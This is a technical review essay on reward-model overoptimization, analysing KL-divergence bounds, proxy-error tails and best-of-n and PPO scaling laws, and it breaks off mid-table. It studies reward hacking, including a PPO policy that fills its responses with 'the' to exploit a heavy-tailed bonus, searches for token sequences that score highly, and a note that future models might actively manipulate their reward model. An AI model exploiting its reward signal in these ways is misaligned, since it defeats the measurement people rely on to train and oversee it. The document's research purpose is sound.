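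*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) extends this approach to soft best-of-n, which picks one of the n responses at random, favouring those with high proxy rewards. Its bound on gold reward also has a term that grows with the square root of KL and a separate term for proxy error. The paper infers that, for a fixed n, some intermediate strength of preference for high scores balances the two. This is reasonable practical advice, but the first term is only an upper limit, so raising it doesn't guarantee a higher gold reward.

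### A proxy with no gap

In their theoretical model, Aouad and colleagues construct a proxy that no optimizer can exploit on average. Each response's proxy reward is the expected value of its gold reward, given all the preference data. A policy that chooses responses using only those data has no further information about the gold rewards, so its mean gold reward equals its mean proxy reward. This holds at every K, whether the labels are exact or noisy.

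In the Gaussian example, the expected gold reward given the proxy is half the proxy reward. Halving every score doesn't change which response wins under best-of-n, and tilting the policy towards the halved score with twice the λ gives the same policy. At K = 8, the gold gain is still 2.83, but the proxy gain is now also 2.83, because halving corrects for the proxy's noise.

With such a proxy, raising the proxy reward either raises the gold reward or leaves it unchanged. Under this model, the gold reward should therefore plateau once the data run out, not fall. Aouad and colleagues warn that letting K grow faster than the data support risks overoptimization, but in their construction the extra KL leaves the gold reward unchanged.

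The equality holds on average over the gold rewards that could have produced the data, weighted by correct prior probabilities. A real experiment has one fixed gold model, and nothing guarantees that the trained proxy's scores are correct expectations. Still, the result implies that uncertainty about the gold reward isn't enough to make the curve fall. For that to happen, the proxy must be wrong at high scores in a way that someone with the same data and the right prior could have corrected.

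### What the bound explains

If σ is close to the measured spread, the bound explains why returns to KL diminish. If the upper tail is also roughly normal, the bound helps explain why the best-of-n proxy curve is nearly straight. The curve's small departures from a straight line are consistent with a skewed distribution with a slightly thinner tail, but nobody has published the 2022 proxy distributions needed to check this.

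The peak in gold reward, the decline after it and PPO's low efficiency are all compatible with the bound, but none of them follows from it. The best-of-n decline depends on the gold reward of the responses the proxy scores highest, and σ_proxy and σ_gold give no information about that. The tails of the proxy error give some information, because they limit the gap between proxy and gold reward.

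## What can a curve reveal about the tails of the proxy's error?

The best-of-n formula, α√K − βK, subtracts a loss proportional to K. Mroueh's bound for sub-gamma scores, a class that includes exponential tails, also has a term proportional to K. If the proxy gain is about a·d, where a is a constant and d = √K, as it roughly was at larger distances in 2022, the gap between proxy and gold is (a − α)√K + βK, which has the same form as the sub-gamma bound. The reinforcement learning formula instead gives a gap of (a − α)d + βd log d. Between d = 3 and d = 10, log d rises only from 1.1 to 2.3, so this gap grows only slightly faster than the sub-Gaussian bound, which is linear in d.

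It is tempting to conclude that best-of-n exposed an exponential tail in the proxy error, or that reinforcement learning exposed a nearly Gaussian one.

### One error distribution, two laws

The tail of the proxy's error is a property of the error's distribution under the reference policy, before any optimization. In their experiments on proxy size, Gao and colleagues used the same reference policy and the same kind of proxies for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, so the error had the same distribution for both. If the fitted law revealed the tail, that distribution would have to be both exponential and nearly Gaussian, which is impossible.

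The difference must come from the optimizers, because PPO can increase the KL divergence through changes that don't affect the proxy reward, while best-of-n and exponential tilting can't. Those two methods gave similar laws in Aouad and colleagues' experiments on the amount of preference data.

Even for a single method, the data may not determine which law holds. A quadratic in d fitted the win rates reported by Rafailov and colleagues about as well as the formula with d log d, so if we inferred the tail from the law, the data would support an exponential tail and a nearly Gaussian one about equally.

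An exponential error that is independent of the gold reward wouldn't make the gold reward fall. Suppose the gold reward is standard normal and the error is exponential with a standard deviation of 1. Tilting towards the proxy with strength λ, which must stay below 1, raises the mean gold reward by λ and the mean error by λ/(1 − λ). The rise in mean error is the gap between the proxy and gold gains. At K = 2.7 nats, the gold gain is 0.8 and the gap is 4, and at 7.1 nats, the gold gain is 0.9 and the gap is 9. The gap grows roughly in proportion to K because the proxy reward keeps rising, while the gold gain levels off just below 1. In the 2022 best-of-n results, by contrast, the proxy gain was close to a straight line in d, and the term linear in K came from the gold reward.

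### What a best-of-n curve identifies

The gold gain from best-of-n is a weighted average of g(u), the mean gold reward of responses at proxy rank u. Exact gains for every n would determine g(u) but nothing else about the two rewards. They would give all the moments of g(u), and the moments of a bounded function on an interval determine the function.

The tail of the error isn't part of g(u). Suppose a developer replaces every proxy reward P with exp(P). The ranking stays the same, so best-of-n picks the same responses and the gold curve doesn't change. But if P was normally distributed, the new proxy reward is log-normal, so the error now has a heavy tail. Khalaf and colleagues also rely on the ranking staying the same when they convert proxy rewards to a uniform distribution before analysing the gold curve.

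Adding the proxy curve fixes the scale and gives the mean error at each proxy rank, but not the scatter around that mean. For example, the gold reward might include a heavy-tailed quality that the proxy ignores entirely. That quality would give the error heavy tails, but best-of-n wouldn't change its average, so neither curve would show it.

### The quadratic law as a parabola

If the proxy reward is close to normal at each prompt, the best-of-n formula has a simple interpretation. Let z be the proxy reward in standard deviations above its mean. The winner's average z is about 1.33d at n = 1,000, with a standard deviation of only 0.35, so the gold gain at a given d is close to the expected gold reward of responses with z = 1.33d. Substituting d = z/1.33 into the formula gives

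expected gold reward ≈ (α/1.33)z − (β/1.77)z².

This is a downward parabola in the proxy reward. With the earlier illustrative coefficients, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, it is 0.60z − 0.11z². Adjusting it slightly to average zero under the reference policy gives 0.6z − 0.12(z² − 1). For n = 10, 100, 1,000 and 60,000, the adjusted parabola gives gold gains of 0.72, 0.85, 0.79 and 0.48, while the formula gives 0.67, 0.80, 0.76 and 0.53. The expected gold reward peaks at z = 2.5, so it declines only among the 0.6% of responses that the proxy scores highest.

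The parabola still doesn't determine the tail of the error. If the parabola continued forever, the error would have an exponential tail, because the square of a normal variable has one. If it levelled off beyond five standard deviations on either side, and the remaining scatter was normal, the error would be sub-Gaussian. The two cases would give almost the same curve, because only about 1.7% of sets of 60,000 responses contain a response with z above 5.

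The bound and the consequences of independence give three tests that use a measured curve to learn about the error's distribution. The papers discussed so far don't offer such tests.

### Testing the size of the gap

The sub-Gaussian bound limits the gap to √2·σ·d. Rearranging it gives the smallest σ compatible with each measured point:

σ ≥ gap / (√2·d).

Researchers can measure the standard deviation of the error from reference responses and compare it with the largest of these values. For a normal error, σ equals the standard deviation, so a curve that requires a larger σ rules out a normal error with the measured standard deviation.

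Best-of-n has a slightly stricter limit than the square-root-of-KL bound. The selected response's error can't exceed the largest error among the n responses, so the gap can't exceed the expected maximum of n errors minus their mean. For normal errors at n = 1,000, this limit is about 6% below the bound.

Passing the test reveals little about the error's tails, because an optimizer may use much of its KL divergence on changes that don't raise the error. Failing it over a finite range can rule out a particular σ, but it doesn't rule out sub-Gaussian error in general or show that the tail is exponential or heavier, because some larger finite σ would fit any finite set of points.

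A much looser limit on the gap applies whatever the error's tail. Mroueh shows that the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n, which is the average squared deviation of the probability ratio from 1, is at most (n−1)²/(2n−1). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the gap is then at most the error's standard deviation times the square root of that bound, or 22.3 standard deviations at n = 1,000. A larger measured gap would mean that researchers had underestimated the standard deviation, perhaps because their sample missed rare large errors.

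*When is Goodhart catastrophic* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) studies selection for a proxy that equals the true goal plus an error. A comment on the post cites a related theorem by Cassidy Laidlaw, which bounds the difference between proxy and true reward using chi-squared divergence and a minimum correlation between the two rewards. According to the comment, limiting chi-squared divergence is restrictive because it prevents a policy from making any outcome exponentially more likely than under the reference policy.

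### Testing for a fall below the starting point

If the error is independent of the gold reward, best-of-n can't push the mean gold reward below its starting value, no matter how heavy the error's tail is. The same holds for any policy obtained by multiplying each response's initial probability by a weight that never decreases as the proxy reward rises, then normalizing.

Among responses with the same error, those with higher gold rewards also have higher proxy rewards, so they never get lower weights. The covariance between weight and gold reward within each such group is therefore zero or positive. If the error is independent of gold reward, every group has the same mean gold reward, so moving probability between groups doesn't change the overall mean. The gold gain, which equals the overall covariance, then can't be negative.

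A best-of-n gold curve that falls below zero therefore shows that the error depends on the gold reward. Thomas and Kwa state the same limit, without this proof, in reply to a reader who objected that ending up where you started is hardly catastrophic. They said that a worse outcome would require an assumption about how the error depends on the goal.

For best-of-n, the test is reliable but rarely useful. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the gold gain returns to zero only at about 24 million samples. PPO can optimize far enough for the gold gain to return to zero, but the proof doesn't cover PPO, because it can drift towards worse responses with the same proxy reward.

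### Testing for any decline

Under the stricter assumption that the error is independent of the gold reward and has a log-concave density, a higher proxy reward never lowers the expected gold reward. The gold reward therefore can't fall at any point on a best-of-n curve.

For a response with proxy reward c, the probability density of a gold reward v is proportional to f_gold(v) × f_error(c − v). Raising c to c′ multiplies this product by f_error(c′ − v)/f_error(c − v). When f_error is log-concave, this ratio never decreases as v increases, so raising the proxy reward shifts probability towards higher gold rewards. Increasing n only selects higher proxy rewards, so it has the same effect.

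Any decline that isn't sampling noise therefore means that the error depends on the gold reward or lacks a log-concave density, so the error can't be both exponential and independent of the gold reward.

Gold reward can decline even when the proxy's errors are independent of it and have no heavy tail. Suppose the gold reward is standard normal and the proxy adds a bonus of 4 to a random 1% of responses. The gold gain is 1.40 at n = 10 and 1.57 at n = 30, falls to 1.0 at n = 300, and recovers to 1.5 at n = 1,000. At n = 300, the selected response usually has the bonus, but it is the best of only a few that do. By n = 1,000, about ten responses have the bonus, so the selected one must also have a fairly high gold reward.

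A heavy-tailed proxy error can cause a lasting decline in gold reward. Thomas and Kwa condition on the proxy reward exceeding a threshold, which is similar to best-of-n. If the error is independent of the gold reward and has a fairly regular tail that is heavy, and sufficiently heavier than the gold reward's, the mean gold reward eventually returns to its starting value as the threshold rises. In one of their examples it rises first, because mild selection increases both the error and the gold reward. Stronger selection favours the error almost exclusively, because one enormous error is more likely than a large error combined with a high gold reward.

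### Declines with Gaussian tails

When the error depends on the gold reward, even normal tails can produce a decline. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) consider questions whose answers are either correct or incorrect, with normally distributed proxy rewards in each group. Accuracy rises and then falls if correct answers have the higher mean and incorrect ones have the larger standard deviation.

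Suppose correct answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.4. In a random pair with one of each, the correct answer wins about 72% of the time, so best-of-2 beats a single sample. Yano and colleagues estimate where the best incorrect answer catches up as

n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)],

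which is about 23 in this example. As n grows further, accuracy tends to zero. The gold reward is only ever 0 or 1 and the proxy rewards are normal within each group, so the error is sub-Gaussian. Accuracy ends up below its starting value because the spread of the error depends on whether the answer is correct.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give an example in which the gold reward is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when the gold reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise, so it is sub-Gaussian and averages zero at every value of the gold reward. The expected gold reward still peaks at about 0.9, for responses with a proxy reward near 1.75, and falls to about 0.3 at a proxy reward of 4, because most responses that reach 4 are ordinary ones with a large error. Kwa and colleagues give the limit at very high proxy rewards as zero,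 but it is actually 1, because gold rewards near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high threshold. Their main point still holds, since with independent errors of the same variance the expected gold reward would grow without limit.

### Which explanation fits the 2022 decline?

Kwa and colleagues attribute the decline in gold reward measured by Gao and colleagues to dependence between the proxy's error and the gold reward. They found that open reward models have light-tailed scores, and they state a theorem that weakening the KL penalty eventually raises the gold reward without limit if the errors are independent and light-tailed. The theorem is too broad as stated, because their definition of light tails includes exponential tails, and with those the gold gain in the earlier example never passes 1. Their result for threshold selection avoids this problem by requiring a lighter tail. Neither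 result rules out a temporary dip in the gold reward, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

The proxy reward's own distribution offers a way to check. If the gold reward is normal with variance σ_gold² and the error is independent of it, then

expected gold reward at proxy reward c = mean gold reward − σ_gold² × (slope of log f_proxy at c).

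This is a version of Tweedie's formula, a standard result in statistics. It follows from differentiating the proxy's density, written as an average of normal densities centred on the possible errors. The expected gold reward can therefore fall only where log f_proxy curves upwards, meaning that the proxy's tail thins more slowly than an exponential with the same slope at that point.

A proxy tail like that would also tend to bend the proxy curve upwards. In the example with a random bonus of 4, the proxy gain per unit of d rises from about 1.5 at n = 10 to 2.1 at n = 300, while for a normal proxy it barely changes. The best-of-n proxy curves from 2022 bent slightly downwards. If the gold rewards were roughly normal, dependence is therefore a better explanation than independent heavy-tailed error. This isn't proof, because the curves are averages, and a minority of prompts could have proxy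 curves that bend upwards without the average showing it.

Dependence is also plausible for other reasons. In the earlier example of a proxy that overvalues length, the longest responses would have both large errors and low gold rewards. In a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, resources are limited and the proxy omits some of the things people value, so optimizing the proxy takes resources away from those things. Gao and colleagues noted that some of the toy environments in that work produced curves very similar to their own.

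### A worked example with invented data

Suppose researchers run best-of-n on 1,000 prompts and measure the proxy and gold gains below. Within prompts, the proxy reward has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 0.66. These invented numbers come from the parabola above, plus independent normal scatter in the gold reward with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| n | d | Proxy gain | Gold gain | Gap | Smallest possible σ |
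|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.51 | 0.85 | 1.66 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 0.79 | 2.45 | 0.71 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 4.27 | 0.48 | 3.79 | 0.85 |

At n = 60,000, the gap requires a σ of at least 0.85, well above the measured standard deviation of 0.66, so the error isn't normal with that standard deviation. A curve that stopped at n = 100 would not have revealed this.

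The gold gain falls from 0.85 to 0.48 but stays positive. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error of each mean is about 0.02, so the decline is far too large to be noise. The decline rules out independent error with a log-concave density. The proxy gains exactly match those of a normal distribution, which also counts against independent heavy-tailed error. Dependence is therefore the natural explanation.

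The data don't reveal whether the error's tail is exponential or sub-Gaussian, because that depends on what the parabola does beyond the sampled range.

### The choice of scale

The gap and the error both depend on the scale of the proxy reward. Suppose the researchers in the example multiply every proxy reward by 0.6, so that one extra unit of proxy reward predicts one extra unit of gold reward on average. The error's standard deviation drops to 0.53. At n = 60,000, the proxy gain becomes 2.56, the gap becomes 2.08 and the smallest possible σ becomes 0.46. Because 0.46 is below 0.53, the error now passes the gap test, even though it still contains the square of a normal variable and so isn't normal.

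Rescaling the proxy doesn't change the gold curve, so the two tests based on a fall in gold reward are more robust. If the gold reward falls, no positive rescaling of the proxy can make its error both independent of the gold reward and log-concave.

### Averaging over prompts

When a curve averages over prompts, the gap test should use the error's spread within prompts, as the bound does. The pooled spread is larger and can hide a violation. For best-of-n, the right spread to use is the average of the prompts' standard deviations, since K is the same for every prompt when responses don't repeat.

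If the average gold curve declines, independence or log-concavity must fail for at least some prompts, but a minority of prompts could cause the whole decline. The parabola may also not describe the curve for any single prompt. If gold reward rose steadily with proxy reward at every prompt and then dropped sharply at a different point for each, the average could still be a smooth hump.

### Errors in the measured KL

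The best-of-n formula overstates K when responses repeat, which makes d too large and the smallest possible σ too low. The gap test may then miss a violation, but the error won't produce a false one. The error doesn't affect the other two tests, which don't use K, but it can affect the fitted law because it stretches the horizontal axis more at large n, changing the shape of the curve.

PPO's sampled estimates of K can be too high or too low. If the true value is 50 nats and the estimate is 40, the smallest possible σ comes out 12% too high, which could make a normally distributed error appear to fail the test.

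## What do direct measurements of reward tails show?

Researchers can measure a reward's tail directly, rather than infer it from an optimization curve, by drawing many responses from the reference policy, scoring them and looking at the extreme scores. Most published measurements cover either the proxy reward or the gold reward, but the ceiling on the gap depends on the proxy error, which is the difference between the two.

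### Proxy, gold and error can have different tails

The error is large when the proxy reward is high or the gold reward is low. If all three scores are centered, an error above t requires a proxy reward above t/2 or a gold reward below −t/2, so

Pr(error > t) ≤ Pr(proxy > t/2) + Pr(gold < −t/2).

A tail is light if it falls at least as fast as some exponential. If the proxy's upper tail and the gold reward's lower tail are both light, the error's upper tail must be light too, whether or not the error depends on the gold reward. If both rewards are sub-Gaussian, then σ_error is at most σ_proxy + σ_gold. This bound may be loose, because two rewards that agree closely have a much smaller error than the sum suggests.

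We can't infer the tail of the error from measurements of the proxy reward alone. In the parabola example above, the proxy reward is normally distributed, but the error can have an exponential tail. A heavy-tailed proxy can also have zero error, if the gold reward is heavy-tailed and the proxy copies it perfectly.

### Reading a tail from samples

A normal quantile plot compares sorted scores with the values that a normal distribution would produce. Researchers subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation and plot the i-th smallest of n scores against the normal quantile at probability (i − ½)/n. Normally distributed scores lie close to a diagonal line. If the points at the upper end rise above the line, the tail is heavier than normal. With 8,192 scores, the highest should be about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean for a normal distribution and about 8.7 for an exponential one.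 An exponential quantile plot compares the scores with an exponential distribution instead, so the points bend upwards if the tail is heavier than exponential and downwards if it is lighter.

The Hill estimator helps detect power-law tails, in which the chance of exceeding t falls like t^(−a). It divides each of the k highest scores by the (k+1)th highest and averages the logs of these ratios. For a power law, the result estimates 1/a and stays roughly constant over a range of k.

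The Hill estimate has two weaknesses that matter for reward models. First, adding a constant to every score changes the estimate, even though a reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If the two highest scores are 5 and 4 and the next is 3, the estimate is 0.40. Adding 10 to each score reduces it to 0.11. Second, some heavy tails aren't power laws. If the chance of exceeding t is exp(−√t), the moment-generating function is infinite, but the estimate falls from about 0.37 for the top 1% of scores to 0.26 for the top 0.1%. An estimate that keeps changing as the threshold rises therefore doesn't rule out a heavy tail.

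### Why a heavy tail defeats a KL limit

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward has a heavy upper tail and a finite mean under the reference policy, some policy has an arbitrarily high mean proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Their construction picks a threshold t, which rewards exceed with a small probability p under the reference policy, and raises that probability to c/t. The relative probabilities on each side of the threshold don't change. The extra responses are worth at least t each, so the mean rises by about c or more. The KL divergence is less than

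(c/t) × log(1/p).

For a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than the threshold t, so K, the number of nats needed for a given gain, shrinks to zero as t rises. For a purely exponential tail, log(1/p) is proportional to t, so K stays roughly constant. For a normal tail, log(1/p) grows with t², so K rises with t.

This can take very little KL when the tail is exp(−√t). That distribution has a standard deviation of about 4.5, so a normal score with the same standard deviation could gain at most 0.63 at K = 0.01.

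| Threshold t | New chance of exceeding it | K (nats) | Rise in mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0099 | 10 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.0010 | 10 |
| 10 billion | 1 in 10 million | 0.0100 | 1,000 |

The theorem applies to language models because a model's next-token probabilities can, in principle, produce any distribution over complete responses. The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but not that training would produce it.

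If the gold reward has light tails, a policy with almost no KL divergence can have almost no gold gain. With σ_gold = 1 and K = 0.01, the gold reward can rise or fall by at most 0.14. When the proxy reward rises sharply while the gold reward barely changes, the result is what Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. They don't need to assume that the error is independent of the gold reward here, only for the results on light-tailed error and threshold selection described earlier.

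A bounded proxy reward prevents unlimited gain, but clipping the reward can create a new error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose profits are heavy-tailed. Clipping its reward would remove its incentive to account for the full size of the largest gains and losses.

### Open reward models look light-tailed

To see whether real proxies have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two public reward models that had done reasonably well on a standard benchmark. One was the OpenAssistant project's model based on Pythia 1.4B, and the other was Starling 7B-alpha, from researchers at Berkeley. Kwa and colleagues scored sequences of random tokens and text written by Meta's Llama 2 7B-chat.

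| Reward model | Responses | Normal quantile plot | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 random sequences | Approximately normal | None reported |
| Starling 7B | 30,000 random sequences | Heavier than normal | Exponential plot inconclusive, Hill estimate about 0.20 in part of the range |
| Starling 7B | 16,000 texts from Llama | Approximately normal | Exponential plot bends downwards, Hill estimate doesn't settle |

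For the second row, the paper's text names Llama 7B-chat as the model that scored the random sequences, but the plot names Starling. A stable Hill estimate of 0.20 would correspond to a power law with a = 5, but the estimate fluctuated elsewhere in the range.

The Llama texts are more relevant to the bound than random tokens are, because the bound concerns responses from a reference policy and few reference policies write random tokens. But the Llama texts weren't answers to ordinary prompts, since each began with five random tokens. The sample also pools one response from each of many openings, so it could miss a heavy tail that occurs for only a few prompts.

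Kwa and colleagues then used an automated search to find token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that returned it 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would have a K of 13.35 nats, but its mean reward would rise by only about 0.026 points. To match the ceiling for a normal score at that K, the sequence would need a reward about 520 standard deviations above the mean. The search therefore found high-scoring sequences, but not the enormous rewards at low K that the theorem requires.

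Kwa and colleagues consider light-tailed proxy scores a strong indication that the error is also light-tailed. They acknowledge that a heavy-tailed error and a heavy-tailed gold reward could cancel in the proxy, but think this is unlikely. They had no gold reward for these responses, so they couldn't test its lower tail or measure the error directly.

### Gold scores have a longer lower tail

Aouad and colleagues found the negatively skewed gold scores within individual prompts, using 8,192 responses to each, which avoids the problem of pooling scores across prompts. They chose the four prompts without looking at the scores. The prompts were about scrolling with the scripting language AutoHotkey, an agent that uses modal logic, topics for motivational stories, and railway recruitment exams.

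Skewness is the average cube of the standardized scores and is negative when the lower tail is longer. Excess kurtosis is their average fourth power minus 3 and is positive when extreme scores contribute more than they would in a normal distribution. Both are zero for a normal distribution. The prompt with the most skewed scores had a skewness of −0.75 and an excess kurtosis of 1.19. For 8,192 normal scores, the standard errors would be about 0.03 for skewness and 0.05 for excess kurtosis, so chance doesn't explain these departures from zero. The quantile plots also deviated from the diagonal, particularly in the tails.

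The longer lower tail matters because very low gold rewards can produce very large errors. If a response gets an ordinary proxy score but a very low gold reward, the error is large even though the proxy's distribution has no outlier.

These numbers don't determine which class the lower tail belongs to. The negative of the sum of seven independent exponential variables has a skewness of −0.76 and an excess kurtosis of 0.86, similar to the values for the most skewed prompt, and its lower tail is exponential. But other distributions with the same skewness and kurtosis have sub-Gaussian tails.

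Aouad and colleagues also had proxy scores for these responses, which their best-of-N experiments required. They could have put the two rewards on a common scale and subtracted one from the other to get the error for 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. Their paper reports the gold distributions for four prompts but no error distribution.

### Experiments that make the tail heavy

Because public reward models rarely show heavy tails on ordinary text, researchers have added them artificially. These experiments can show what heavy tails would do but not how often they occur.

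Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with a gold reward and an independent error, running 100 trials at each n, up to 65,536. The gold reward's standard deviation was twice the error's whenever the error's was finite. With a normal error, the gold reward kept rising. With log-normal or Student-t errors, it rose and then began to fall at roughly n = 100 to 1,000 in five of six combinations. In the sixth, it peaked near the end of the tested range. With a Lévy-distributed error, which has an infinite mean, the gold reward never improved significantly.

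Kwa and colleagues also trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with PPO. A reward model supplied the gold reward, and the proxy added a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often a response contained the word "the". The responses filled up with "the" and the proxy reward passed one billion, despite a KL penalty that adjusted itself towards a fixed target. The researchers note that the outcome depends on the training settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

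Zhang and colleagues explain that a KL limit can fail even though the gain from best-of-n stays of order (log n)^(1/θ), because a policy doesn't have to use best-of-n every time. In an example adapted from theirs, a policy runs best-of-n with probability 1/log n and otherwise returns a single random response. KL divergence is convex, so K is at most (1/log n) × [log n − (n−1)/n], which is below 1 nat for every n.

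The occasional large reward still raises the mean. For the tail exp(−√t), the gain increases from about 8 at n = 1,000 to 12 at n = 60,000, and keeps growing in proportion to log n. For a normal score with the same standard deviation, the gain would fall from 2.1 to 1.7 over the same range, because the maximum score grows too slowly to compensate for running best-of-n less often.

Zhang and colleagues propose limiting the Rényi divergence instead. At order 2, the best policy gives no weight to responses below some reward threshold and weights the rest in proportion to how far their reward exceeds it. Exponential tilting would use weights that grow exponentially with reward, and for a heavy-tailed reward those weights have an infinite mean.

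They tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy and a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy. A separate reward model, not used for training, supplied the gold scores. To make the proxy heavy-tailed, they raised the absolute value of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 and kept its sign. With a power of 8, a reward of 1 stays at 1, a reward of 3 becomes 6,561, and a sub-Gaussian reward becomes sub-Weibull with θ = 0.25.

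Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it usually rose and levelled off. The transformation preserves every ranking, so it would not have affected best-of-n. The collapse must therefore depend on how reinforcement learning responds to the size of the rewards. The Rényi penalty may have done better partly because it was stronger, since Zhang and colleagues used the same coefficient for both penalties and the Rényi divergence is never smaller than the KL divergence.

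In another test, they added Weibull noise to the reward, and the gold reward again rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties. They report no KL runs for that test, so it doesn't show that the Rényi penalty was better than a KL penalty.

Zhang and colleagues stress that they don't claim the original proxy was heavy-tailed. They also trained a policy to attack weaknesses in a public reward model, and it reached unusually high scores without any change to the reward. The KL-penalized policy had a heavier upper tail of rewards than the Rényi-penalized ones, and its gold reward eventually declined. These scores came from policies that had already learned to exploit the reward model, but the bound depends on the tail under the reference policy, where the same responses might be extremely rare.

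### Correct and incorrect answers

When every answer is either correct or incorrect, the proxy error within each of these two groups is the proxy reward minus a constant. Measuring the proxy scores of each group separately therefore also measures the error.

Yano and colleagues measured reward tails for mathematics and programming problems. They took an existing collection of 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of problem and generating model, and scored the responses with six public reward models. Correct answers had higher mean scores, while incorrect answers often had higher variance. The main exception was the 4-billion-parameter Skywork model.

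A difference in variance between the groups means the error depends on the gold reward, and no positive rescaling of the proxy can remove that dependence. This is direct evidence from real reward models of the kind of dependence that could explain the decline in the 2022 curves. However, it comes from problems with checkable answers, whereas the 2022 experiments used open-ended instructions.

Whether best-of-n keeps improving depends on which group has the higher extreme scores. At small n, it helps if a correct answer usually beats an incorrect one in a random pair. At large n, the most extreme scores decide the outcome. Yano and colleagues combine the two conditions into four patterns:

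| | Correct answers win at the extreme | Incorrect answers win at the extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer usually wins a random pair | Accuracy improves | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| Incorrect answer usually wins a random pair | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy declines |

A heavy tail in the overall proxy reward can therefore be harmless, or even helpful. Suppose half of all answers are correct, and the chance that a score exceeds t is t^(−3) for correct answers and t^(−6) for incorrect ones. Both tails are heavy, and so is the tail of the error. But among 10,000 responses, the best correct answer typically scores about 17 and the best incorrect one about 4, so best-of-n picks a correct answer about 99.96% of the time. Swapping the two distributions would reduce its accuracy to about 0.04% without changing the overall distribution of proxy scores.

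Independent heavy-tailed error can't produce this improvement, because the largest errors would be equally likely for correct and incorrect answers. In the example, the largest positive errors occur mainly on correct answers, so selecting for error also selects for quality.

Separating the groups normally requires knowing which answers are correct. Yano and colleagues instead fitted two normal distributions to the scores of a prompt's responses. They treated the distribution with the higher mean as the correct answers and stopped sampling once they predicted that the other would overtake it, but never before 32 responses. With RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, the reward model for which accuracy fell most often, the method raised accuracy on the problems where best-of-n eventually got worse. It didn't help where accuracy kept rising, and it can fail if the incorrect answers have the higher mean.

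## How far can the fitted curves be extrapolated?

A fitted curve is most useful beyond the range already measured, such as when a developer wants to know whether much harder optimization would still help. The best evidence that such predictions can work is the 2022 test of predictions made in advance with the best-of-n formula, d(α − βd).

### A true advance prediction

Gao and colleagues predicted the curve up to n = 60,000 using gold rewards only up to n = 1,000, and the new data matched the prediction well. This extended the range 60-fold in n but only about 1.7-fold in KL, from about 6 to 10 nats.

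| | Data used to choose the formula | End of the prediction | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples, n | 1,000 | 60,000 | 60 times |
| K (nats) | 5.9 | 10.0 | 69% |
| d | 2.43 | 3.16 | 30% |
| Proxy gain, if the proxy reward is normal | 3.24 | 4.27 | 32% |

The 30% increase in d from n = 1,000 to n = 60,000 was enough to distinguish the best-of-n formula from a plausible alternative, the reinforcement learning formula d(α − β log d). For example, the coefficients of the reinforcement learning formula can be chosen so that its curve agrees with the earlier illustrative best-of-n curve (α = 0.8, β = 0.2) at d = 1 and at n = 1,000. Up to n = 1,000, the two curves never differ by more than 0.07 standard deviations of gold reward. At n = 60,000, the best-of-n formula gives 0.53 and the reinforcement learning formula gives 0.72.

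The formula also had to predict the average quality of responses that had barely influenced the earlier data. Best-of-1,000 picks a response from the top 1/60,000 by proxy reward only 1.7% of the time, while best-of-60,000 does so 63% of the time.

For prompts with repeated responses, the step may have been shorter than the table suggests, because the formula for K then gives only an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues proved. If the highest-scoring answer to a prompt has a reference probability of 1 in 1,000, K can't exceed log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, however many samples best-of-n draws. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 then increases the true d by about 8%. This probably affected few prompts.

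Repeating the test over another 30% of d would take about 60 million samples per prompt.

### Other extrapolations in the same paper

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted α and β to the early part of each curve and compared the extrapolation with the later data. This is a weaker test because they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula, and had rejected an alternative because it extrapolated worse. The test shows that early data can supply usable coefficients once the right formula is known, but not that anyone could have chosen the formula from the early data alone.

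When extrapolated, the same formulas gave proxy rewards that were too low, so their success with the gold reward doesn't show that they are reliable in general.

All these tests also used the same family of policies, the largest of which had 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues didn't think these models were capable enough to actively manipulate the reward model. They expected that later systems might be, and that the fitted laws might then break down, possibly abruptly, so they advise caution about extrapolating. Data on how d affects weaker policies can't show whether this will happen, because the change would come from the policy's abilities.

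### Where the formulas contradict the bound

If the gold reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, the bounds on gold gain and gold loss require the gold gain divided by d to stay between −√2·σ and √2·σ. Both formulas eventually predict values outside this range.

For best-of-n, the gold gain divided by d is α − βd. It starts at α, which must be no more than √2·σ, and falls steadily. It drops below −√2·σ when

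d > (α + √2·σ)/β.

For reinforcement learning, the ratio is α − β log d, which violates the limit on losses when

d > exp[(α + √2·σ)/β].

It also violates the limit on gains close to the origin, where the formula's slope is infinite. This happens when

d < exp[(α − √2·σ)/β].

A best-of-n curve with the invented values α = 1, β = 0.2 and σ = 1 shows how far apart the milestones are.

| Point on the best-of-n curve | d | K (nats) | Samples needed |
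|---|---|---|---|
| Gold gain peaks | 2.5 | 6.25 | About 1,400 |
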